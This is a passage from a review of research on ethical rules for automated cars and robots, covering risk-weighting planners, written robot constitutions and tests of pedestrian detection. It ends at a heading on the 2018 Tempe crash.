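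The bans seem to add a lot of travel time mainly because the car without a rule always speeds. It covers a mile of city street in 103 seconds at 35 mph, while a law-abiding car takes 144 seconds at 25 mph. Judging by the first two rows, slowing down for crowds takes only about 6% longer than keeping to the speed limit.

The stricter ban and the cautious examples have identical costs, presumably because they produce the same driving. In a model with so few states, a list of what is forbidden and a list of what is allowed can amount to the same rule. Costs can rise quickly when a designer adds places to avoid, such as the school and college in the last row.

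A large penalty budget interferes less with the car's task, but it lets the car concentrate its violations in one place. In one example with a budget of 9, the car uses up the whole budget on the first road by driving at the speed limit through heavy pedestrian traffic, then drives carefully for the rest of the trip. People on that first road would bear all the extra risk. A ban gives the car no such budget.

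The trial doesn't measure how many injuries a ban prevents, because the simulated city has no individual pedestrians or collisions. The car obeys the ban because the planner considers only policies that comply. The ban concerns speed, which the car controls. A ban on hitting pedestrians, written in the same form, would rule out every trip because no trip is free of risk, a problem Huemer describes. When no policy satisfies the rule, Svegliato and colleagues call the system unrealizable and tell the developer to reconsider the rule or the model.

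They also ran a small user study in which seven experts in planning and robotics had to program a car to break certain speed rules at most once per trip on average, and never to exceed the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. Each expert did this twice, once by adjusting the rewards for the trip and once by writing a separate rule with a penalty budget. Every separate rule produced the fastest permitted driving, while most of the adjusted rewards produced a car that broke the requirements or drove more slowly than necessary. The separate rule also took less time to write, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45 for adjusting the rewards. This is some evidence for keeping an ethical rule separate from the rewards for travel time, although the group was tiny and the rule limited violations instead of banning them entirely.

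### Sharing risk among road users

A ban on speeding does not settle how close a car should pass to a cyclist when that means moving towards an oncoming lorry. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner for this kind of choice. At every time step it generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one imposes on every road user. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. For a collision between road users A and B, the harm to A is

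$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v_A-c_{\text{area}}}}, \qquad \Delta v_A=\frac{m_B\,u}{m_A+m_B}, \qquad u^2=v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2$$

- m and v are the masses and speeds of the two road users.
- α is the angle between their directions of travel.
- u is their speed relative to each other.
- Δv_A is roughly how abruptly the collision changes A's speed.
- c₀, c₁ and c_area are numbers fitted to American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

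H is the probability of a serious injury or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the formula separately for people inside and outside vehicles. They left out age and sex, in line with the German rules.

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the formula gives Δv = 9.5 m/s for her and 0.5 m/s for the car. This 20 to 1 ratio comes entirely from their masses. A planner that counts only harm to its own passengers therefore gives very little weight to avoiding her.

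For each road user, the planner uses only the highest risk reached at any moment of the trajectory, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. Driving close beside a cyclist for three seconds therefore counts as no worse than being equally close for an instant.

The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels. At the bottom are those that the car physically cannot drive, followed by those that lead to a predicted collision and those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. All other trajectories are valid. The car takes a trajectory from the highest level available, so it may exceed the maximum risk only when it has no valid alternative. The maximum risk thus works much like a prohibition with a fallback. In one illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists is too risky, so the car stays behind them. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose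 a value for the maximum risk, because they think society has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

Within a level, the planner compares trajectories by a cost. For valid trajectories the cost includes comfort and progress as well as risk, but when no valid trajectory exists only risk counts. Leaving aside a term for responsibility, the risk part is

$$J = w_B\,(\text{average risk}) + w_E\,(\text{average difference in risk}) + w_M\,(\text{worst possible harm})^{\gamma}$$

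The first term is lowest when total risk is lowest. The second favours trajectories on which everyone bears a similar risk. The third depends only on the most severe harm that could occur, however unlikely, with an exponent γ of at least 1 to reduce its influence.

The weights can change which trajectory the car takes. Suppose trajectory A gives the passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05, trajectory B gives each of them 0.045, and the worst possible harm is the same on both. The average risk is 0.03 on A and 0.045 on B, and the difference between the two people's risks is 0.04 on A and zero on B. The car adds the weighted average and the weighted difference, and picks the trajectory with the lower sum. If both weights are 1, the sum is 0.07 for A and 0.045 for B, so the car takes B. If average risk has a weight of 0.53 and equality a weight of 0.12, the sum is 0.021 for A and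 0.024 for B, so the car takes A.

The responsibility term reduces the weight given to a person who caused the danger, for example by stepping out illegally. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that this will discourage people from running in front of cars that they expect to stop. A ban on hitting pedestrians makes no such reduction. The reduction is hard to apply fairly because, as the researchers acknowledge, somebody who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker.

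They ran the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised risk only to its own car, and a standard planner with no risk term. Among each planner's 100 highest risks, those to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while those to the car itself were similar.

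In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) took the weights from an online survey. After he removed people who had clicked through too quickly, 247 participants remained, mostly young men and mostly German. Their answers gave mean weights of 53.5% to average risk, 34.7% to worst harm and 11.7% to equality. He then added up the harm from all the simulated collisions in 2,000 scenarios.

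| Planner | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to everyone else | Harm to pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

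Compared with the selfish planner, the planner using the survey weights reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% and raised harm to the car's occupants by 6%. Most of the reduction came from counting other people's risk at all, since a planner that only minimised average risk did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists. That planner also had the lowest total harm. There were few collisions, so a gap as small as the one between 1.50 and 1.58 is weak evidence of a real difference.

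Using the equality principle alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best but did far more harm to occupants. A planner can make risks more equal by endangering people who were safe, even when this helps nobody else. Minimising the worst harm did badly for everyone, including the vulnerable people it might seem to favour. It ignores probability, so a remote chance of a terrible crash can outweigh a likely moderate one. The survey participants nevertheless gave this principle about a third of the weight.

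The totals are weak evidence of how often such cars would hurt people on real roads. Many of the scenarios are deliberately dangerous, and the winning programs in two phases of a 2023 competition on CommonRoad solved only 36% and 50% of them. Other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so a vehicle behind may drive slowly into it. Geisslinger could not test responsibility for that reason. Only the simulated car can hit walls and road edges, which inflates the harm to its occupants. The harm scores also come from a model, so any error in it affects both the car's planning and the evaluation of the results.

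### Learned limits and other drivers' perspectives

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula to train a driving program by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The program earned points for progress, a suitable speed and smooth driving, and 25 points for reaching the destination. It lost 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road.

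Li and Okhrin trained a driving program on 1,300 recorded scenes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, and tested it on 75 others. Its ethical rule was a separate limit on accumulated risk, which combined average risk, equality and worst harm. At the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a version that limited only the risk to itself and 0.398 for a program with no risk term. Individual results varied widely, so the difference between 0.071 and 0.099 is far less convincing than the difference between either figure and 0.398.

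Li and Okhrin also tested a version that had no limit but included the same risk in the reward as a penalty, which allows a fairly close comparison of a constraint with a weight. The penalty version imposed a risk of 0.158 on others, more than twice the 0.071 of the version with the strictest limit. But the version with the strictest limit also replayed rare dangerous moments more often during training. Without these replays, the version with the limit imposed a risk of 0.165, no better than the penalty version. Both 0.158 and 0.165 are far below the 0.398 of the program with no risk term.

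The limit was also weaker than a hard constraint in a motion planner. It applied to the expected total of future risk, so a safe moment could offset a dangerous one, and only one version converged in training while meeting the limit. In the tests, the limit still changed some important choices. On a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic, the program with the limit stayed behind a cyclist, while the program with no risk term tried to squeeze past.

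For pedestrians and cyclists, the risk calculation used their recorded paths, with random errors added. The program tracked only the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, so it would leave out the fifth-nearest person in a crowd at a crossing. Li and Okhrin assumed that its information about everyone it tracked was accurate.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that risk-sharing planners such as Geisslinger's estimate everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. A car in a lorry's blind spot may predict exactly where both vehicles will be, while the lorry driver doesn't know the car is there. The car then rates its manoeuvre as safe, although it is dangerous from the driver's position.

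Tolksdorf and colleagues tested an egoistic planner that used only the car's view, an altruistic one that used only the views of others, and a collective one that averaged the two. The researchers had no reliable model of how well other people could predict the car, so they ran the altruistic and collective planners with low, moderate and high uncertainty. Including one egoistic run, each of the 683 scenarios was run seven times. Of these scenarios, 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American highway.

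Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the risk cost to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the risk cost to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7%. At a T-junction, the collective planner let another vehicle pass, while the egoistic planner turned in front of that vehicle. When other road users could predict the car's behavior well, the collective planner sometimes drove more assertively and merged into a narrower gap. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result. It put its own car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

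These percentages describe estimated risk, not collisions, and other road users again did not react. The scenarios mainly involve encounters between vehicles, so they provide little evidence about pedestrians.

Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same neural network as Geisslinger's group, Wale-Net, to predict how other road users would move. They found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the next few moments, so they replaced such predictions with a simpler calculation. The problem also affects Geisslinger's results, because an overconfident prediction would distort the probability of a collision in Geisslinger's planner, and with it the comparison between a trajectory's risk and the maximum acceptable risk.

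### Whether a ban has had a fair test

These comparisons do not show whether a plain prohibition protects people better or worse than a planner that weighs risks. Svegliato and colleagues tested bans but measured only how much they hindered the trip. The other three groups measured danger to people, but mostly compared different ways of weighing it. Their selfish planners are not equivalent to a prohibition, because a ban on hitting pedestrians requires a car to avoid them even when its own passengers are safe.

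Geisslinger's planner with no risk term may be closer to a ban on harm. If it keeps the step that discards predicted collisions, it follows a crude ban, in which it avoids hitting people where they will most likely be and otherwise drives to its goal. Its high harm score would then be evidence against bans that ignore uncertainty, but not against a ban that keeps a margin for unexpected movements.

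A fair trial would compare two planners on the same scenes, with the same predictions and candidate trajectories. One planner would discard every trajectory whose chance of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist exceeded a limit, then choose the fastest of the rest. The other would weigh everybody's risk against travel time. Researchers would adjust both until their average travel times matched, because otherwise the slower planner would probably look safer just for being slow. They would then count injuries to pedestrians and cyclists separately from injuries to everyone else, and record how often the first planner's limit ruled out every trajectory and what the planner did in those cases.

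The result would probably depend on the scenes tested. The weighing planner should do well in ordinary overtaking, because it always counts the benefit of leaving a cyclist extra room. The ban should do better in scenes where the weighing planner could let a long delay outweigh a high risk to one person. A trial with only one of these kinds of scene would favour one design.

A planner can also combine the two approaches. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, score a car's behaviour from the viewpoints of a cyclist, the car's driver and a policymaker who wants traffic rules obeyed. Each score has its own minimum, and the car plans again if any score falls below its minimum. A high score for the driver therefore cannot offset a low score for the cyclist, as it could in a weighted sum.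 Setting the minimums still means choosing what to tolerate. With the paper's settings, the policymaker's score falls from 1 to 0.67 when the car is 2 metres over the centre line, which a minimum of 0.6 would permit but 0.7 would not.

### Robots with written rules

Robots in homes and offices receive a much wider range of instructions than cars do, and some developers write the robots' prohibitions in ordinary language. *AutoRT* (2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a system that assigned tasks to a fleet of mobile robots with arms. One AI model described the images from a robot's camera, and a language model proposed tasks the robot could do there. The system then checked each task against a "robot constitution", a short list of written rules, before a robot attempted it.

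The constitution begins with a version of Asimov's laws without the inaction clause, which Gerdes and Thornton had also dropped for cars. More specific rules forbid tasks that involve people, animals or other living things, to protect them, and tasks with sharp or electrical objects, to protect anyone nearby. Other rules describe the robot's limits, for example that it has only one arm.

AutoRT collected about 77,000 trials over seven months in office buildings, with up to 20 robots working at once. This shows that such a system can run at scale, but not how many accidents its written rules prevented, because the robots also stopped automatically when the force on their joints became too high, and a person with an off switch kept them in sight.

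Those safeguards were necessary because the constitution checks tasks, not movements. "Wipe the table" breaks none of its rules, but it becomes dangerous if somebody puts a hand in the way of the moving arm. A force limit can address that danger without interpreting the task, like the contact limits in the standard for industrial robots. The ban on tasks with people prevents injuries during such tasks, but it is so broad that the robot can't hand someone a glass of water.

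*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests how well AI models judge whether an instruction is desirable. The benchmark gives a model the instruction and a written description of a situation, with an image in some parts. The model answers either unaided or with a constitution to consult, and the benchmark compares its answer with human judgement. Some of the situations come from hospital injury reports.

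The constitutions range from general principles to detailed rules. Asimov's Three Laws, for example, apply to almost anything, but the model has to work out what counts as injury. A rule such as "Do not put a plastic bowl on a hot stove" is easy to apply but doesn't cover putting a paper towel there. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* therefore also tries an automatic method that amends rules to make them more precise. With the best generated constitution, the model's answers matched people's judgments in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with no constitution or a human-written one.

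That figure alone does not show how safe a robot would be in use. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 instructions, ten of them harmful, and its judge misclassifies 15.7% of each kind. The judge would let through one or two harmful instructions and refuse about 155 harmless ones. The owner would probably notice the refusals first and might relax the rules to stop them. A useful test therefore has to use a realistic mixture of instructions and report the two kinds of error separately.

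*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents a later version of the benchmark that adds generated videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe. This is closer to a robot's situation, where a correct judgement is useless if it comes after a cup has fallen. But the model still only answers questions about a video and does not have to stop a robot arm.

### From a fact about the scene to a limit on movement

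A robot can carry out an acceptable instruction in a dangerous way. If someone asks it to move a cup of water across a desk, the shortest path may pass over an open laptop. Ordinary collision avoidance would allow this path because the cup never touches the laptop.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for such cases. The software uses cameras to build a three-dimensional map of the scene with each object named. A large language model then lists unsafe combinations, such as water above a laptop, and the software turns each one into a limit on where the arm may go, how carefully it must move or how far it may tilt what it is holding. A control barrier function, the kind of filter that Zheng and colleagues discuss for cars, keeps the arm's commands within these limits. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated the filter on a real arm in a kitchen,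 steered either by a person or by a learned program.

The laptop rule requires the arm to keep the cup out of the whole column above the laptop, because spilled water falls, whereas an ordinary obstacle blocks only the space it occupies. If the laptop measures 35 by 25 centimetres and the designer adds 5 centimetres on every side, the forbidden column covers 45 by 35 centimetres, or about 22% of a desk that measures 120 by 60 centimetres. Protecting a keyboard, a phone and a stack of papers in the same way could leave no permitted route across the desk, which is a small version of the freezing robot problem.

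The filter can fail even when each part works as designed. If the language model doesn't list water near a power strip as a danger, the controller has no limit to enforce and will move the cup there. If the laptop is missing from the map, the language model's knowledge about laptops doesn't help. The mathematical guarantee covers only the last step, from a stated limit to a safe movement, and it depends on an adequate model of how the arm moves. A demonstration in one kitchen shows that the steps can work together, but not how often they would fail across thousands of kitchens.

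## Tests of whether machines recognise what is protected

In the driving simulations, the planner received everyone's position from the simulator. On a street, the software has to find people itself. Researchers have tested this ability on different kinds of system. A research detector is a published program that draws boxes around people and objects in stored images. A driver-assistance product, such as automatic emergency braking, supports the human driver of an ordinary car. A full driverless system combines several sensors with a map and a planner, and has no driver to correct its mistakes. Results for one kind do not apply to another. For example, a research detector may miss a pedestrian whom a driverless taxi would find with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

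Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. A pedestrian usually counts as found if the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. The miss rate is the percentage of pedestrians the detector does not find (false negatives). The detector gives each of its boxes a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold.

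### Wheelchairs, canes and posture

For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and labelled more than 28,000 images. They trained seven research detectors on part of the footage, tested them on the rest, and scored them by average precision, which reaches 100% only if a detector finds everybody in a category without false alarms. One of the best detectors, YOLOX, scored 88.9% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs but only 16.2% for people with canes. No detector scored above 26.5% for cane users. A cane is thin, and the detectors often labelled its user as a pedestrian without a mobility aid.

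That mistake is harmless under a rule against hitting people, because the cane user still counts as a person, but it would defeat a rule that gives cane users extra time to cross. A car would probably not match the wheelchair result, because the volunteers were graduate students who shared three wheelchairs, and the camera was fixed to a four-metre pole, whereas a car's camera is lower and moves. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an older collection of over 17,000 images, which shows only indoor settings such as hospitals.

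*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) used 467 photographs to test whether research software can tell types of wheelchair apart. The software did well on clear images and worse under strong blur. The test was meant to help automated vehicles accommodate wheelchair users as passengers, so it does not show whether a car would avoid a wheelchair user on the road.

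Posture and orientation also affect detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight research detectors on street images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed an average of 22.5% of the pedestrians. They missed people with straight, closed legs 6.8 percentage points more often than people who were striding or bending a knee. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than those facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than those facing away. The side view matters most for safety, because someone crossing in front of a car usually appears side-on. These gaps remained when the researchers excluded pedestrians who appeared smaller in the images, so distance does not explain them.

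Hidden legs made a larger difference. The miss rate was about 21 points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was out of view, compared with 12 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 points for part of the head. A person stepping out from behind a parked car often shows only the head and upper body at first, when the software has the least time to react. None of the categories covers somebody lying or crawling in the road, so the study provides little evidence about the most unusual postures.

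### Children, skin tone and darkness

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight research detectors on four collections of street images. Annotators labelled 19,524 pedestrians as adults and 591 as children. The test included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so everybody was fairly easy to see.

| Images | Adults missed | Children missed |
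|---|---|---|
| All | 23.75% | 43.89% |
| Day | 18.80% | 41.25% |
| Night | 37.72% | 63.20% |

The gap between the first two figures is 20 percentage points, and every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. The more accurate detectors were more uneven than the averages suggest. Cascade R-CNN missed about one adult in 20 but more than one child in four. PRNet, the least accurate detector overall, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. The night-time result for children is less certain because the published percentages are consistent with a group of only 71.

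Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they are small and fill less of the image. If so, a detector will recognise a child later than an adult. Suppose a detector can find only figures above a certain height in the image, and it first finds a 1.75-metre adult at 30 metres. A 1.10-metre child reaches the same height in the image only at about 19 metres. The car in the opening example needed 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it would stop for the adult but hit the child at about 18 km/h.

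The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues in which detectors performed worse on people with darker skin. That study used two detectors and one collection of images. Li and colleagues found average miss rates of 30.15% for light-skinned people and 29.71% for dark-skinned people. Three of their eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, and the other five showed no significant difference. Their data included only 789 people labelled as dark-skinned, all from one American collection. Given these limits, neither study shows how a current car would perform.

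Darkness raised the miss rate for every group and produced a gap between men and women. By day, the detectors missed about 17% of both men and women. At night, they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

### Emergency lights

The flashing lights that help drivers notice an emergency vehicle can disturb a detector. For *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine filmed cars fitted with emergency lights through the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products. They then ran four research detectors on the footage, because they had no access to the software inside the products.

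In footage from a Tesla Model 3, one detector gave the same car a confidence of 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. The light scatters inside the lens and changes the colours the camera records. With one blue light, the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rhythm that an optical sensor pointed at the light measured.

The effect depended on the lamp and the surroundings. With one detector, Faster R-CNN, confidence in detecting a car under a blue light stayed above a threshold of 0.9 in about 90% of frames. Under a red and blue light, confidence fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames. The problem was worst in the dark. In one series of recordings from five metres away, the lowest confidence score was 0.59 in darkness and 0.95 in bright daylight.

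Feldman and colleagues began this work after Teslas crashed into parked emergency vehicles, but they warn that their results may not explain those crashes. They also tested a fix that runs a second detector alongside the original. The second detector has extra training on images of emergency lights, and separate software removes glare from its input. For two of the detectors, the fix raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest confidence by 0.33. It ran at 30 to 50 frames per second, which is fast enough for driving. Because it keeps the original detector's boxes and adds others, it can also add false positives.

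### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested whole cars instead of stored images. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crossing at night. All three had automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance product. The researchers varied the mannequin's clothing and set the street lighting to off, 10 lux or 20 lux (the level American guidance recommends for crossings). They ran each combination up to three times, 167 trials in total.

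The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the trials overall, but the Subaru Forester hit it in only one of its 53 trials, while the Honda CR-V hit it in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The next table shows how much each car slowed before impact when its headlights were on low beam.

| Mannequin's clothing | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Slowed only with street lighting | 30% unlit, 31% at 10 lux, 84% at 20 lux | 100% |
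| White | Slowed only with street lighting | 34% on average | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | Never slowed | 53% to 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | Never slowed | Never slowed | 100% in all but one trial |

The Mazda slowed for a mannequin in plain black, but not once the strips were added to its limbs and major joints, where they help human drivers recognise a moving person. Kidd and Spivey do not know why, but suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate fragments instead of one human figure. Road workers wear similar strips, though usually on bright fluorescent material, which the trials did not include.

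The Subaru's results show that the problem is not inherent in emergency braking. But three cars are too few to establish how common the fault is. Kidd and Spivey also point out that testing organisations all use mannequins built to the same specification. A manufacturer could tune its software to the standard mannequin and still produce a car that fails to detect people in other clothes.

Earlier IIHS research, summarised in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025), found that these braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. Kidd and Spivey note that the benefit disappears on unlit roads at night, where the risk of death is highest.

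### Errors that persist

A car gets many chances to recognise a pedestrian, because its camera may record 30 frames a second. If a detector misses her in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if her clothing causes the miss, the next frame will show the same clothing, and the chance of five misses in a row stays near 10%.

Suppose something persistent hides the pedestrian from the detector throughout a share q of all encounters. In the other encounters, the detector misses her independently in a share r of frames. The chance of n misses in a row is then

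$$P = q+(1-q)\,r^{\,n}$$

| Encounters with a persistent cause (q) | Random misses in other encounters (r) | Average share of frames missed | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The detector in the last row has the best average accuracy, but it is 2,000 times more likely than the detector in the first row to miss a person in five consecutive frames. Five frames last a sixth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. Random misses therefore delay braking a little, but a persistent miss can last until the car hits the person. Real errors usually fall between these extremes because consecutive frames look similar.

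Tests on separate images do not show whether a detector misses the same people every time or only in some frames. The 43.89% miss rate for children could mean that a detector misses each child in about 44% of frames. If those misses were independent, the chance of missing a child in ten frames in a row would be about 1 in 4,000. The same rate could also mean that the detector never finds 44% of children, which would be far more dangerous. The IIHS trials are more informative here because each lasted for a whole approach, and two cars never slowed in the trials with the strips.

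Emergency lights cause an intermediate kind of error. If a detector runs at 30 frames per second and misses a police car for one continuous fifth of each flash cycle, then at 1.3 cycles per second it misses the car for nearly five frames in a row out of every 23. A planner that keeps the car in memory through these gaps can still brake, but one that starts afresh after each gap may keep putting off braking.

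### Altered signs

People can also deliberately cause a persistent error by changing how a sign looks. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues reported that markings resembling wear made a neural network classify stop signs as 45 mph speed limit signs. Lu and colleagues replied that year that standard detectors still recognised the altered signs as stop signs every time.

Galliott and Scholz, who want weapons to recognise a red cross in much the same way, agree with Lu. They explain that Eykholt's group tested a classifier, which names the object in a picture already cropped around the sign. A car or weapon needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole scene at changing distances and angles. They find it hard to imagine an alteration that would defeat a detector in every condition, but call for more research.

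Their argument does not rule out an alteration that works on one product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving, and claims to be the first such demonstration.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test on commercial cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried sign alterations from three earlier papers against the driver-assistance systems of four recent car models. The alterations had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration. In the other two, both involving the same car, they hid a stop sign in all three attempts. The average success rate was 6.7%, whereas the earlier papers had reported an average of 51.6% on software for which the alterations had not been designed.

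This result is reassuring for most of the tested combinations, but an attacker needs only the one that works. The researchers drove at 5 mph in an empty car park on sunny afternoons, so the figures may not hold at higher speeds or in bad light. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it counts all sales of five brands when they tested only four models.

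One reason for the low success rate may be that three of the four cars remembered a sign by its location. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still displayed or cleared the sign as though it were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If it has an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten such moments, it keeps the sign hidden throughout only 35% of the time.

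The same memory makes a false sign more dangerous, because the car has to detect it only once. If the car had a 10% chance of detecting the false sign at each of ten moments, it would accept the sign 65% of the time. Remembering things by location also works only for things that stay in place. It would be useless for a child and could be wrong for a school bus's stop arm, which the driver folds back in.

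### Misses and false alarms

Lowering a detector's confidence threshold makes it miss fewer people but also report more people who are not there. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured the first effect at several thresholds.

| Confidence threshold | Missed by Cascade R-CNN | Missed by F2DNet | Missed by YOLOv12-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 11.4% | 19.8% |
| 0.50 | 8.1% | 20.1% | 31.3% |
| 0.75 | 10.8% | 39.5% | 62.0% |

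The study did not count false positives, so the table does not show that the lowest threshold is best. If a low threshold produced one false pedestrian in every 10,000 frames, a car processing 30 frames per second would detect one about every five and a half minutes. A car that braked hard each time would soon cause a rear-end crash, and its owner would probably switch the system off.

The software can wait for several detections in a row before it brakes. This removes nearly all random false positives, but it delays the response to real people and does not help when a false positive persists, as with a life-size picture of a person on the back of a van. A better compromise is to vary the response with the confidence of the detection. The car can ease off the accelerator when it may have detected a person and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger. Slowing unnecessarily does little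 harm, and a lower speed gives the sensors more time to detect whether a person is there.

### Recognising an obstacle or recognising a child

A rule against hitting children works only if the software detects that something is there, recognises it as a person, and recognises that person as a child. Suppose it gets the first step right 99% of the time, the second 95% and the third 80%. The car would then apply the rule to only 75% of the children it meets. It would apply a rule against hitting people to 94% of them, and a rule against hitting any obstacle to 99%. A rule about ambulances may require even more steps, since the software might have to recognise the type of vehicle and whether its lights are on, while the lights disturb the camera.

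If Kidd and Spivey are right about the reflective strips, a rule about obstacles could have helped there too. The car would only have needed a sensor to register a solid object in its path, without recognising the object as a person.

Under such a broad rule, the software still has to distinguish solid obstacles from steam, blowing leaves and empty bags, or it will brake for all of them. The rule cannot rank a pedestrian above a parked car, which Gerdes and Thornton's rules require. It also gives the vehicle no reason to slow down for a child still on the pavement, or to stop for a loading school bus that it could pass without touching.

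A designer can use both kinds of rule. The ban on collisions would cover every solid obstacle, and the narrower categories would only add precautions, such as a lower speed near children. If the software mistakes a child for an adult, the car won't take the extra precautions but still has to avoid hitting the child.

### Other sensors, tracking and maps

None of these tests involved a full driverless system, and a developer could reply that such a system has better ways to recognise people. Lidar supplies its own light, so it does not need street lamps, and it measures an object's shape and distance directly. Radar measures distance and relative speed. If a camera misses 10% of pedestrians and lidar independently misses 1%, a car that brakes when either sensor detects somebody would miss 0.1%.

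The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software combines the two. If it brakes only when both agree, perhaps to avoid false alarms, it misses 10.9%, which is worse than the camera alone. The misses may also not be independent, because a parked van blocks both sensors' view. Two of the three cars in the IIHS test had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that never slowed for the reflective strips had radar. A second sensor is therefore not enough if the software doesn't act on what it detects.

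Tracking software can bridge short gaps between detections, but it has to start from a detection, so it cannot help with a person the detector never finds. Feldman and colleagues added three trackers to one of their detectors, and none made up for the detections lost to flashing lights.

Trackers can also confuse people's identities. In one of the Montreal videos, which contained 35 labelled tracks, the trackers that Liu and colleagues tested produced between 407 and 1,543 tracks. Each time a tracker starts a new track for the same person, it may have to estimate that person's speed and direction again. In a related failure, Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

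Maps help with things that stay in one place. A car with an accurate map can identify a stop sign even if somebody has altered it, and can slow down near a school before its camera detects any children. But a map does not show where the children are, and it may be out of date after roadworks.

The last response is to treat an unknown object as protected until the software can rule that out. The prohibition then still applies when the software is unsure how to classify a person, but this does not help if the sensors register nothing. It also increases false positives, and in a crowded street it could bring back the freezing robot problem.

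Treating every unknown object as a pedestrian makes more sense for braking than for swerving. Under Gerdes and Thornton's ranking, a car that followed this policy might swerve into an occupied vehicle to avoid a cardboard box. It could instead slow down or stop for an unknown object, and steer towards something else only if there is stronger evidence that the object is a person.

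## Crash investigations and fleet records

An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from nearly 110 metres away, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Treating unknown objects as pedestrians might have saved her.

### Tempe, 2018

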